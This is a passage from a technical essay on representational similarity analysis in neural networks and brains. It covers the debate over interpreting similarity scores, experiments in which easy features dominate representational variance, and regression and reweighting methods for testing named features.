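Holism also makes partial scores hard to interpret. Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, describes an objection by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore. If the content of each point depends on its relations to all the others, we can compare two networks' whole spaces but not their individual representations. It is then unclear what two networks with a score of 0.8 have in common.

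Kieval defends RSA without claiming that geometry is all there is to representation. Kieval treats RSA as an idealisation, like the frictionless plane in physics, which deliberately simplifies a system to bring out a pattern. For example, researchers who compare networks with brains might keep only the most responsive voxels and treat the rest as noise. This choice affects the result. In one data set, the separation of faces from bodies almost vanished when the analysis included 10,000 voxels. Kieval considers such choices legitimate if there are good theoretical and empirical reasons for them.

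On this view, the patterns that matter are causal patterns, which are regularities stable enough to support useful predictions. For example, one could predict a chess program's next screen from the state of every pixel, but thinking in terms of knights and rooks is far easier and only slightly less accurate. Kieval argues that systems that solve similar tasks tend to develop similar causal patterns, and that researchers can use RSA to test whether a network and a brain region share one. If they do, researchers can manipulate the network and draw conclusions about the brain, even when they are unsure exactly what either represents.

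Grujičić disputes this on two grounds, and the first is the choice of distance. Using correlation distance instead of Euclidean distance assumes that the overall strength of a response carries no information. The choice affected the result of an fMRI study of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. The study tested whether neurons there respond to a single view of a face or respond alike to mirror-image views, such as 45° to the left and to the right. Correlation distances favoured the single-view hypothesis, but Euclidean distances fitted both equally well. Grujičić concludes that RSA cannot establish that a network and a brain share a mechanism until someone shows which kind of distance matters for recognising objects.

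The other ground is the mimic effect. Kieval infers that a network and a brain with matching geometries have the same causal patterns linking stimuli to their internal mechanisms. Grujičić replies that their geometries can match even when one tracks shape and the other texture.

The pixel experiments support this objection. On the modified images, the pixel network and the normal network have nearly the same geometry, so by Kieval's test they share a causal pattern. But manipulating one would lead to false conclusions about the other, because removing the pixel reduces the pixel network to chance and leaves the normal network unaffected. Kieval could answer that causal patterns must be stable under perturbation, so a match that disappears when one pixel is removed doesn't qualify. That would preserve the definition, but then a high score on one set of stimuli would not be enough to establish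 a shared causal pattern.

Grujičić suggests checking whether a similarity measure predicts how similarly two systems perform, particularly on unusual stimuli. Bo and colleagues made such a comparison and found that RSA correlated moderately with similarity in performance, so individual pairs of networks could easily match under RSA despite having different features. Grujičić considers direct intervention on neural populations the best test.

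## Experiments in which one feature dominates the score

In the pixel experiments, networks with different features matched because the stimuli confounded those features. Varying the features independently, as the four crossed stimuli do with colour and shape, removes this confound but does not ensure that every feature a network encodes affects its score.

Suppose a network encodes colour with weight 3 and shape with weight 1. On the crossed stimuli, its squared distances are 1 for pairs that differ in shape, 9 for pairs that differ in colour and 10 for pairs that differ in both. Its Pearson score is 0.995 with a colour-only network and −0.41 with a shape-only one. A linear readout could recover either feature perfectly, but anyone who saw only these two scores would conclude that the network ignores shape.

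As before, the negative score comes from the small set. With many images of each kind, the distance tables for colour and shape become uncorrelated, and the two scores approach

w_c² / √(w_c⁴ + w_s⁴) and w_s² / √(w_c⁴ + w_s⁴),

where w_c and w_s are the weights of colour and shape. For weights of 3 and 1 they are 0.994 and 0.11. The fourth powers are the reason a moderate difference in weight has such a large effect. Colour has three times the weight of shape, so it has nine times the variance in the activations and 81 times the variance in the squared distances, and the correlation depends on the squared distances.

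### Early experiments with controlled features

To test whether training produces such imbalances, researchers need networks whose features they know. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built data sets for this purpose in *What shapes feature representations?*. Each image in one data set shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained vision networks to report a single feature, then compared the networks on images in which shape, texture and colour were uncorrelated.

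Another data set consisted of strings of 32 binary digits instead of images. Half of each string carried an "easy" feature that a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried a "hard" feature, the exclusive or (XOR) of two digits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A linear layer cannot compute XOR from the digits, so a network needs at least one hidden layer to extract the hard feature.

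On the binary strings, a network trained to report both features had representations very similar to those of a network trained on a label that followed the easy feature. Its representations were much less similar to those of a network whose label depended only on the hard feature. CKA, Euclidean distances and Spearman correlations all gave similar results.

Some of this resemblance may come from structure that both networks had before training. Untrained networks also resembled the easy-feature networks more than the hard-feature ones, and a linear classifier could decode the easy feature from an untrained network with about 75% accuracy.

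For the image networks, even the score between two copies of the same network depended on the task. Pairs trained on shape had a mean score of 0.624, and pairs trained on texture, which is harder to learn, had a mean of 0.408. Untrained pairs scored 0.619. On this evidence, a score of 0.4 would be normal for two texture networks but low for two shape networks.

### Two features learned equally well

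In most of their experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks until they could output the value of every feature almost perfectly on new inputs, so poor learning of the hard feature does not explain the imbalance in those experiments.

Lampinen and colleagues' basic network took a string of binary digits as input and had four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. The easy feature was the value of one digit. The hard feature was whether the number of 1s among four other digits was odd. The two features were statistically independent, and each had its own output unit, which computed a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. They describe the features as having the same computational role because the network does the same thing with both once it has computed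 them.

They measured how strongly the penultimate layer represents a feature f by predicting the activations from the value of f alone:

R²_f = 1 − E‖φ(x) − φ_f(x)‖² / E‖φ(x)‖².

Here φ(x) is the representation of input x minus the average representation, φ_f(x) is the prediction from linear regression, and E is the average over test inputs. For a yes-or-no feature, the prediction is the mean representation of all inputs with the same answer, so R²_f is the share of the variance that separates the "yes" inputs from the "no" inputs.

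*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up essay addressed to neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. A tenfold difference in variance corresponds to weights of about 3.2 and 1, close to those of the colour-and-shape network above. A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no trace of the hard feature. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's outputs for the easy feature were still perfectly accurate, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance.

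The network uses the hard feature, although that feature's direction has only about a twentieth of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues defined a feature's direction as the difference between the predicted activations with and without the feature, and added or subtracted multiples of it while the network ran. Shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's output for that feature on every input, and did not change its other output, for the easy feature, unless the shift was extremely large. Shifting them along the easy feature's direction had the corresponding effect.

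In the 2025 essay, networks trained on both features looked very similar under RSA to networks trained on the easy feature alone and very different from networks trained on the hard feature alone, as the calculation with weights 3 and 1 would predict. The high score is correct in the sense that both networks compute the easy feature. The low score is easier to misread, because the networks in that comparison both compute the hard feature, which barely affects the score.

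### Networks that share a hard task but look different

The networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar to each other either. In a larger comparison, Lampinen and colleagues trained five networks on each of many pairs of features. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even features could score lower with each other than each did with a network that computed only simple linear features. Cosine distances and Spearman correlations gave qualitatively similar results. The 2025 essay reports the same pattern. Networks trained on several hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks that used the same input digits.

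Two hard-task networks can score lower with each other than with an easy-task network when each combines a common structure with a large idiosyncratic one. As an invented example, suppose the distances in an easy-task network follow the raw input digits almost exactly, while those in each hard-task network correlate with the digits at 0.5 and otherwise follow a pattern peculiar to that network. If the peculiar patterns are unrelated, each hard-task network scores about 0.5 with the easy-task network, but the two hard-task networks score only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with each other. This explanation accounts for the order of the scores, but the researchers did not test it.

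This result shows a problem with using agreement between copies of a network as a noise ceiling. The easy-task networks exceed that ceiling for the hard-task networks, even though they cannot do the hard tasks. Lampinen and colleagues warn that the same could happen with brain data. A model could reach the ceiling by reproducing the features that everyone represents the same way, yet lack features that each person represents differently.

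### Why the hard feature takes up less variance

One cause is that the network learns the easy feature almost immediately, and features learned first tend to take up more variance. Learning the hard feature later does not reduce the easy one's share. The easy feature's variance grows most while the network is improving fastest on the hard feature.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the easy feature has more variance because networks learn it first. They trained some networks on the hard feature and added the easy one only after the networks had mastered the hard one. The hard feature had more variance at first, but the easy one soon overtook it. The final gap was smaller than when networks learned both features simultaneously, so learning order explains only part of it.

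How common a feature is also affects how much variance it explains. In another experiment, networks learned two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of the inputs and the other in 10%. The rare features explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty, although the networks output all four correctly every time. The researchers attribute this to training, since a rare feature in effect receives fewer updates and the network learns it later. Part of the difference, however, arises because the features were also rare in the test inputs. A yes-or-no feature present in a proportion p of inputs has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones, so a rare feature would contribute only 36% as much variance even if the network represented it just as strongly. Using test inputs in which all the features are equally common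 removes this part of the effect.

The remaining cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that lead to different geometries. Hermann and Lampinen illustrate this with two networks that compute XOR with two hidden units each. In network P, one hidden unit computes OR (at least one digit is 1) and the other computes AND (both are 1). In network Q, each hidden unit detects one of the two inputs for which XOR is true (01 and 10).

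| Input digits | P: OR, AND | Q: only first is 1, only second is 1 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

P gets the answer by subtracting its second unit from its first, and Q by adding its two units. P gives the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) identical representations and places (0, 0) and (1, 1) furthest apart, at a squared distance of 2. Q does the reverse. The other four pairs have a squared distance of 1 in both networks. The Pearson score is therefore −1, the lowest possible value, even though both networks compute the same function without error.

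P and Q differ in a more basic way than networks A and C, which encoded colour and shape with exchanged weights. A linear map can turn A into C, but no map, linear or not, can turn P into Q, because Q encodes a distinction that P discards. Linear predictivity is perfect for A and C but only 1/3 for P and Q in either direction. P and Q both compute XOR, but from different features, so whether they "share their features" depends on whether the question is about the outputs or the intermediate steps.

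Hermann and Lampinen suggest that real networks trained on XOR have positive scores because a wide hidden layer probably contains some units of both kinds. Some networks would still favour one solution and some the other, which would lower their scores below those of networks trained on a linear feature.

The odd-or-even feature has many more possible intermediate steps. To include them all, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance the 16 possible patterns of the four relevant digits explained together. This covers every step because any function of those digits is a weighted sum of 16 indicators, one per pattern. When the networks were trained on both features at once, the easy feature still explained much more variance than all 16 patterns together. When the networks had learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished, and in some cases the patterns explained slightly more. Learning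 order and the variety of possible solutions together account for the gap in these small networks, but neither does so alone.

### When a different feature dominates

The easy feature does not always dominate. In networks trained with Adam, a common optimiser, and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the hard feature slightly outweighed the easy one, but only at the very end of training. Earlier, the easy feature still dominated, even though the networks had already learned the hard one quite well.

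Architecture can also change which feature dominates. Lampinen and colleagues trained two kinds of convolutional network to report the colour, texture and shape of objects in artificial images. Colour accounted for the most variance in plain networks, but shape did in ResNets, whose connections let signals skip layers, even though both kinds learned colour first. When the images contained two extra objects that the network had to ignore, colour and texture dominated in the ResNets instead.

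Like networks A and C, a plain network and a ResNet trained on the single-object images thus have the same features at different strengths. The researchers do not report the RSA score between them, but it would probably be low for this reason alone. The survey of 35 vision networks put plain convolutional networks and ResNets in the same family, so this difference in feature strength would have lowered scores within that family. The effect may have been small because the survey used penultimate layers, where the imbalance was weaker.

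### Homomorphic encryption

In all these networks, a linear readout can find the hard feature, however little variance it has. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as a thought experiment about a system where this is not true. Ordinary encryption turns a message into a string that looks random to anyone without the key. A homomorphic scheme also lets a computer calculate with the encrypted strings. Each step produces a new encrypted string that decrypts to the result of the same step on the original data. In principle, any calculation built from additions and multiplications can run this way.

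Two computers could run the same program on the same inputs, encrypted with different keys. They would perform the same computation at every step, but the distances between encrypted strings on one computer would have no useful relationship to those on the other or to the data. RSA would detect no similarity, and a linear classifier trained to read out the intermediate results would fail.

The example proves that a system can compute with features that have no simple trace in its activations, so failing to find a feature does not show that the system doesn't use it. It is not evidence that trained networks encode features this way, and Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that they do. They note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which is a possible reason for brains and trained networks to use simpler formats. In an ordinary classifier, the output units compute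 weighted sums of the penultimate layer, so whatever the network outputs must be linearly readable there, and only earlier layers could hold it in a form as opaque as encryption.

### Whether "bias" is the right word

Lampinen and colleagues call the imbalance a bias, but they discuss an objection to the term. A network must compute the easy and hard features differently, so a representation that treats them differently may reflect a real difference rather than a distortion. The imbalance also affects the network's behavior. Smaller disturbances reverse its answers about the hard feature than about the easy one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature if both were highly predictive. In these respects, a measure that gives the easy feature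 more weight describes the network accurately.

They answer that the researcher's conclusions are biased whether or not the representations are. This seems right. RSA measures the geometry correctly, and the error is in assuming that a feature's share of the variance indicates how much it matters to what the network computes.

A different measure would not easily avoid the problem. Soft matching would be affected too, because most units in the basic network responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard one usually carried more about the easy one. A measure that ignored variance and counted every direction equally would mostly compare noise. The basic network has only two outputs, so at most two of the 64 dimensions in its penultimate layer can affect its answers. Reweighting the distances helps only with features that the researcher has already named.

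Researchers can also remove the strongest directions and examine what is left, as Parra did with language models. This can expose weak features, since in the basic network, answers about the hard feature survived the removal of more leading components than answers about the easy one. But it also discards a feature that the network uses, so the new score is no more complete than the old one.

### Larger models and natural data

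Most of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial data. In the basic network, depth increased the imbalance and width made little difference, but this is not enough to predict what happens in models thousands of times larger. Lampinen and colleagues also trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on strings of letters and on sentences from a simple English grammar. Near the output, simple features of the letter strings explained more variance than complex ones, and features the model had to report earlier explained more than those it reported later. For the sentences, the identity of a noun explained much more than whether it was singular or plural, probably because identity has more possible values. Sentence structure dominated earlier in the model, so scores from two layers of the same model can reflect different features.

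In concurrent work, Fel and colleagues found that ResNets trained on the natural images in ImageNet tended to learn simpler features earlier and to rely on them more in their decisions, though complex features still contributed. This is compatible with the small experiments, but nobody controlled the features in ImageNet, so simple features may also be more useful for classifying its images.

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) proposes that the language of a text will dominate a language model's representations if the language is easy to recognise and helps the model predict. If so, two multilingual models could get a high similarity score on sentences in several languages mainly because both separate the languages, whatever else they encode about the sentences. Using sentences in a single language would remove that source of agreement.

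Dominant features do not always change a study's conclusion. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares RSA with a measure that uses only the part of the activity relevant to a classification decision. In a simulation, agreement irrelevant to the task dominated the relevant agreement in the RSA scores but did not affect the other measure. On recordings from monkeys, however, the two measures were positively correlated, and both showed that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet matched the monkeys less well.

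*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that hard tasks should make networks more alike. It proves that if a linear map relates two networks at two adjacent layers, and the task uses every unit in the earlier layer, then the individual units in that layer must match. A task is hard here if it forces a layer to use many nonlinear units. Yamins and Nayebi argue that few minimal networks can solve such a task, which would explain why trained networks and brains often converge.

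This is consistent with the finding that networks trained on hard features look less alike. The proofs concern networks with few or no spare units, while the networks in these experiments had far more units than their tasks required. Under the theory, two ReLU units also match if one is a rescaled copy of the other. Networks A and C would therefore match, so even networks that meet all the theory's conditions could have a low RSA score.

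Lampinen and colleagues suggest that real constraints on learning may produce the convergence, but also that all the systems may simply share the easiest features, which dominate the scores regardless of how important they are. To tell how far each explanation holds for large models, researchers would need to know which features the models compute and how much variance each takes up. Lampinen and colleagues knew the features in their small experiments because they had chosen the tasks, but no list of features exists for a model trained on natural images or text.

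## Testing named features against the distances

A researcher who suspects that a particular feature, such as colour or grammatical number, shapes the distances can test this with a small extension of RSA, even without a complete list of the model's features. The researcher constructs the RDM of a hypothetical network that encodes only that feature and compares it with the real network's RDM. The analysis is then no longer feature-agnostic, because the researcher has chosen which feature to test.

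### Correlation, regression and shared variance

For a feature with values f(i), the feature RDM holds the squared differences m_f(i, j) = (f(i) − f(j))². For a category, the entries can be 0 for pairs that share it and 1 for pairs that don't. The simplest test correlates each feature RDM with the network's RDM, but a strong feature can hide a weak one. When a network encoded colour with weight 3 and shape with weight 1, its RDM correlated at only 0.11 with the shape RDM, even on a large set that crossed the two features.

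Multiple regression fits all the candidate features at once:

d²(i, j) = β₀ + Σ_f β_f m_f(i, j) + ε(i, j),

where ε is whatever the candidates leave unexplained. If the features occupy perpendicular directions, β_f estimates the squared weight of feature f. For the network with weights 3 and 1, the regression gives 9 for colour and 1 for shape, so the weak feature is no longer hidden. For networks A and C, it gives 4 and 1 in one case and 1 and 4 in the other. Their RSA score of −0.04 suggested that they had nothing in common, while the coefficients show the same two features with exchanged weights.

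Attributing a network's distances to particular features is difficult when the feature RDMs are correlated. Suppose colour and shape correlate at 0.8 across a large balanced stimulus set, so that their RDMs correlate at 0.64. If a network encodes both equally strongly, each RDM alone explains 82% of the variance in the network's distances, and both together explain all of it. Only 18% is unique to colour and 18% to shape. The other 64% could be credited to either.

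If the feature tables explained the distances perfectly, the regression would recover the right weights even when the tables partly overlap. Real candidate features always leave something unexplained, and the more their tables overlap, the more this remainder distorts the estimated weights. In ordinary regression with two predictors that correlate at ρ, the overlap multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 1.7 for ρ = 0.64 and 10 for ρ = 0.95. At ρ = 1, infinitely many pairs of weights fit equally well. The uncertainty of the weights has to be estimated by resampling the stimuli, as Schütt and colleagues do for whole scores.

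Partial correlation is another way to separate overlapping features. It measures how well the shape table s matches the network's table n after subtracting from both what the colour table c predicts:

r(n, s | c) = ( r_ns − r_nc r_sc ) / √( (1 − r_nc²)(1 − r_sc²) ).

Partial correlation controls for colour only as well as the colour table describes it. Suppose a network encodes only colour, and encodes it continuously, while the researcher's table sorts colours into red and blue. The table correlates at 0.8 with the network's distances. Shape correlates with those distances at 0.64, because it is confounded with colour, and with the colour table at about 0.51. The partial correlation for shape is then 0.45, although the network ignores shape. Regression has the same weakness, because it also removes only the colour differences recorded in the table.

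### Stimuli that vary features independently

Researchers can avoid the overlap by designing stimuli whose features vary independently. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* (Grootswagers, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) used 256 striped patches, one for each combination of four orientations, four colours, four contrasts and four spatial frequencies (the fineness of the stripes). The four feature RDMs, each with 32,640 pairs, were not reliably correlated with each other. The subjects were people, but the design would work equally well for artificial networks.

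The researchers showed 530 participants three patches at a time and asked which looked most different. They used the resulting 265,000 choices to build an RDM of perceived dissimilarity and correlated it with each feature RDM.

| Feature | Correlation with perceived dissimilarity | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial frequency | 0.567 | 32% |
| Colour | 0.497 | 25% |
| Contrast | 0.118 | 1.4% |
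| Orientation | 0.054 | 0.3% |

The last column squares each correlation to give the share of variance that feature explains. Because the feature RDMs are uncorrelated, no two features explain the same variance, and the shares can be added to give a total of about 59%. With photographs, the feature RDMs would almost always be correlated, so the variance could not be divided this way.

A crossed design also lets researchers test for combinations of features. Grootswagers and colleagues recorded brain activity from 16 other people with electroencephalography (EEG). They trained classifiers on these recordings to distinguish groups of patches that contained the same features in different pairings, much like telling red circles and blue squares from red squares and blue circles. No single feature separates such groups. The classifiers succeeded for four of the six pairs of features, including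 colour with spatial frequency. A regression with only a colour table and a spatial-frequency table would miss combinations of the two, so researchers who expect combinations need to add tables for them.

Crossing every feature with every other makes the stimuli less realistic. Four features with four values each need 256 stimuli, but ten such features would need more than a million. Many natural features cannot be crossed, since no photograph shows a furry car that is otherwise ordinary. Grootswagers and colleagues chose patches with little meaning for control, and acknowledge that other researchers have been moving towards complex, natural images. A network trained on photographs may also respond to striped patches in ways that reveal little about how it represents dogs.

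Even in a crossed design, the size of a coefficient depends on the values chosen for the feature. The contrasts ran from 0.3 to 0.9, and a narrower range would have made contrast look even less important. Grootswagers and colleagues note that their results may depend on the four values they used for each feature.

### Semantic and label templates during training

In language models, researchers can define the feature RDM from theory instead of measuring the feature. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) did this in *Structure Before Collapse* to find out which of two geometries a model has at each stage of training. Earlier theoretical work on classifiers predicts that if every input has exactly one correct label and all labels are equally common, a large enough network eventually gives inputs with the same label identical representations and places different labels equally far apart.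 In this state, called "neural collapse", the distances don't reflect which labels are similar in meaning.

The researchers' simplest artificial language has two colours and four shapes, which make eight labels. Each input consists of a unique number, a shade such as dark red and a variety of shape such as small circle. For this example, the model has to output "red circle". For each pair of the 800 inputs, the semantic template is the number of attributes they share (0, 1 or 2), and the label template is 1 if they have the same label and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained transformers with one to eight layers and widths from 4 to 64, and correlated the inner products of the last-layer representations with both templates throughout training.

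The correlation with the semantic template rose early, came close to 1 in some models, and then fell, while the correlation with the label template kept rising. Both effects were clearest in larger models, so a shortage of units does not explain the early semantic geometry. The pattern was similar in two more complex languages, one with a fixed word order and one with nested phrases. In the nested language, though, narrow models kept more of the semantic geometry to the end.

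These correlations are hard to interpret without a control, because inputs with the same label also share both attributes. The definitions of the two templates imply a correlation of about 0.71 between them in the simplest language, so a fully collapsed model would still correlate strongly with the semantic template. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the same-label pairs. In a collapsed model, all the remaining pairs are equally far apart, so their distances cannot correlate with the template. The semantic correlation still rose early and weakened later, so the labels alone do not explain it.

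The models may still encode colour despite the decline. Late in training, the test rejects only the hypothesis that inputs with a shared attribute lie closer together. If eight labels are equally far apart, a linear readout can still separate the four red ones from the four blue ones, or split the eight in any other way. The models were also trained on the same few inputs for up to 10,000 passes, and Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens in ordinary language models, which are typically trained on fresh text.

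### Templates for cycles

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context is King*, a preprint from the company Zenity, used templates to test whether the prompt can override an order that a language model learned in training. They told models that the days of the week now follow a scrambled order, then asked questions such as which day comes two steps after Monday. For N items in a cycle, the template is the smaller number of steps between two positions,

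T(i, j) = min( |i − j|, N − |i − j| ).

They built one template from the scrambled order and another from the normal one. For each day they averaged the activations at the last position of many prompts, in a layer three quarters of the way through the model, and subtracted the mean over all days. They then computed cosine distances and correlated their ranks with each template. The scores for Gemma-31B, the largest of eight models from three developers, are averages over ten scrambled orders:

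| Template | Days | Months | Clock hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in the prompt | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Normal order | −0.03 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Without a redefinition, the normal order scored about 0.6 to 0.8 for these concepts, so the prompt displaced it. The result doesn't hold for all models. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.08 for the new order of the days, and Qwen-9B kept the normal order.

Subtracting the mean matters because a language model's activations share a large common component that makes all items look alike. David and Fomin also compared the scores with a null distribution that preserves this component, and in the two largest models the scores for every scrambled order exceeded it for all five concepts. Of the 5,040 ways to order seven days, the order in the prompt fitted best. Only 360 templates are distinct, because rotating or reversing a cycle leaves the template unchanged,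 so this result is a little less impressive than it first appears. The new order also appeared when the prompt mentioned a day without asking about the sequence.

A high score for a cycle doesn't rule out related shapes. If the distances between seven days followed an open line, with the last day furthest from the first, they would still score 0.62 against the cycle template. A line is a much less plausible explanation for a score of 0.87 than for one of 0.6. David and Fomin provide separate evidence for the cycle using persistent homology, which detects loops in a set of points. It found a loop when the prompt described a cycle and none when the prompt arranged the same days in a tree.

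### Fitting a weight to every unit

The regressions so far weight features that the researcher has named, whereas feature-reweighted RSA weights each unit of a network, so no one has to say what the unit encodes. Kaniuth and Hebart (2021) developed it in *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis* because plain RSA treats all units as equally important, even though a network may contain the right information at the wrong strengths.

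They first standardise the activation pattern for each stimulus to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between the patterns for stimuli i and j across p units is then an average of products, and the reweighted version inserts a coefficient for each unit:

plain: (1/p) Σₖ xᵢₖ xⱼₖ  reweighted: (1/p) Σₖ βₖ xᵢₖ xⱼₖ.

Regression sets the coefficients so that the reweighted similarities predict the target, such as similarities between brain responses. Some layers had 802,816 units, while the largest image set had 118 images and therefore only 6,903 pairs. Kaniuth and Hebart used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, and scored the fit only on image pairs they had left out of the fitting.

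Kaniuth and Hebart applied the method to seven layers each of three vision networks, with human brain activity and similarity judgements as targets. Reweighting improved the match in 144 of 168 comparisons, 119 of them significantly, and significantly worsened it in 8. It sometimes changed which network matched best. Because fitted models can exceed the usual noise ceiling, they recommend computing a ceiling with the same reweighting.

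In a simulation, reweighting also helped identify the better of two models. One model contained all the relevant features plus a set of irrelevant ones, and the other contained only part of the relevant information. Plain RSA ranked the incomplete model higher. Reweighting suppressed the irrelevant features and reversed the ranking.

In the toy networks, multiplying the colour unit's contribution to A's squared distances by ¼ and the shape unit's by 4 gives C's squared distances, so reweighting correctly shows that A and C encode the same features. B is a rotated copy of A whose units all mix colour and shape. No set of positive weights turns B's distances into C's, but weights of 7.75, −3.5 and 2.125 do so exactly. The negative weight makes two stimuli count as closer the more they differ in the second unit, which makes little sense for a distance. Kaniuth and Hebart allowed negative weights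 in their main analyses, while some earlier researchers ruled them out.

### Hiding a known model among the candidates

Improving every model's fit is not necessarily progress. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) reports this for nine vision networks. The networks might all resemble the cortex, or the fitting might have removed the differences between them. Nobody knows which model is right for brain data, so to find out, researchers need to generate data from a known model and check whether the analysis picks that model.

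Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, did this with 20 vision networks and a data set in which people saw three photographs and chose the odd one out. For each network they fitted a matrix W that turns the activations X into new ones, XW, so that the inner products S between the new activations predict the human choices. Given images a, b and c, the model chooses a with probability

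P(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / ( exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T) ),

so it tends to leave out the image that is not part of the most similar pair. They set T so that the simulated answers were as variable as human ones. On the real data, several networks came close to the noise ceiling after fitting, and none was significantly better than all the others.

They then used one fitted network to generate artificial answers, fitted all 20 networks to those answers from scratch, and checked which one best predicted answers about new images. They repeated this with each network as the source and 30 different samples of trials per source, for 600 tests at each amount of data. If fitting preserved the differences between networks, the source should always have made the best predictions.

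With a few thousand training trials, the source ranked first less than 20% of the time, where chance is 5%. It ranked first less than half the time with 100,000 trials, the size of a typical small experiment, and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. Adding ten more candidates lowered that last figure to about 70%. The errors were also systematic, as a ResNet-50 trained on images with captions often ranked first on answers that other networks had generated.

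Differences in the number of adjustable weights do not explain the errors. When Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 principal components, recovery did not improve. Recovery was worst for networks whose geometry changed most when fitted to the human data, and for those whose fitted representations varied along many directions. With all 30 networks, the winner shared the source's type of training objective in 73.7% of tests and its type of architecture, convolutional or transformer, in 70.3%. Flexible fitting can therefore obscure differences between these types of network that plain RSA detects.

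Less flexible fitting made the source easier to identify but the predictions less accurate. Feature-reweighted RSA fits only one weight per unit, while the figures above come from fitting a full matrix that can also mix units, so feature-reweighted RSA should reduce identification accuracy less. The exact rates also depend on the 20 candidates, and the simulations cover choices between images, not brain recordings or comparisons of two artificial networks.

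### Regression on responses or on distances

A researcher with named features could also predict the responses directly from the features instead of using the distances. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, used simulations to test when this works better than RSA. They generated responses to 200 stimuli from a model with 20 features, then built a rival model by replacing five of the features with others that had the same correlations. The table shows how often each method scored the true model above the rival in 1,000 repetitions, using correlation distance for RSA.

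| Source of the response | Regression | RSA, Pearson | RSA, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 94.2% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| Main axis of the geometry | 97.1% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| The same axis, passed through an S-shaped curve | 95.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

Regression did significantly better than Spearman RSA when the response was a weighted sum of the features, and both versions of RSA did significantly better than regression in the last row. The choice of distance mattered more than the choice of method. With Euclidean distance and Pearson correlation, RSA identified the true model only 85.4% and 83.4% of the time in the last two rows.

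Features unrelated to the response also affected RSA. When Gao and colleagues raised the correlations among ten such features from 0.2 to 0.8, Pearson RSA fell from 91.6% to 76.1%, while regression barely changed. Plain RSA includes every feature in the distances at full strength, so irrelevant features that vary together can outweigh the relevant ones.

They also tested reweighting on simulated brain responses. At low noise, it raised the true model's average match from 0.367 to 0.616 and the rival's from 0.333 to 0.585, so the gap between them shrank slightly. At high noise, where choosing between the models was harder, plain RSA identified the true model 75.0% of the time and reweighted RSA 72.2%. When the noise was correlated across the brain image, reweighting significantly reduced accuracy, from 72.8% to 67.6%.

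Kaniuth and Hebart's simulation seems to show the opposite because it used a different kind of rival model. Their rival lacked some of the relevant information, and the true model was held back mainly by irrelevant features that reweighting could suppress. Gao and colleagues' rival had all but one of the relevant features, plus features correlated with the missing one, so fitting improved it almost as much as it improved the true model. Reweighting is useful when a model has the right features at the wrong strengths, but it helps little in choosing between models that share most of their features, which is probably the usual situation for networks trained on similar data.

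### Features nobody proposed, and features nobody uses

With crossed stimuli and a fixed set of feature RDMs, a researcher can show that a network's distances follow one named feature more than another, or that a proposed feature contributes nothing detectable. Both conclusions apply to the stimuli tested, and a near-zero coefficient does not rule out that the network encodes the feature. The network can encode it in a form that the feature RDM does not describe, as the collapsed language models do with colour.

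The regression can attribute the distances only to features included in the equation. In the striped patches, finer stripes also mean more stripes, so the spatial-frequency RDM is equally an RDM for the number of edges. No analysis of those patches could separate the two, and a researcher could miss the problem despite the crossed design because nobody listed the number of edges as a feature. If the candidate features explain much less than the noise ceiling allows, something is missing, but the unexplained distances don't identify it. A researcher can look at the pairs with the largest errors to form a new hypothesis, then test it with new stimuli. Learned dictionaries can provide candidates that nobody thought of, but someone still has to work out what they mean.

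A good fit also does not show that the network uses the feature. David and Fomin's score of 0.87 could come from a model that arranges the days in the new order but does not use the arrangement when it answers. They tested this separately by replacing the activations for one day with those for another while Gemma-31B was running. In the best layers, the model then always named the day that followed the substitute in whichever order the prompt had set. This shows that the model uses the identity of the day together with the stated order but, as David and Fomin acknowledge, it does not show that the circular arrangement itself carries the information.

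## Comparing networks feature by feature, and testing by intervention

To find features that nobody has proposed, researchers use an algorithm to extract candidates from each network's activations, match them across networks, and then interpret the matched ones. This produces the kind of list needed for a content explanation, showing which features are shared and which are not. The list's accuracy depends on both the extraction and the matching, which RSA can help check.

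### Extracting features without naming them first

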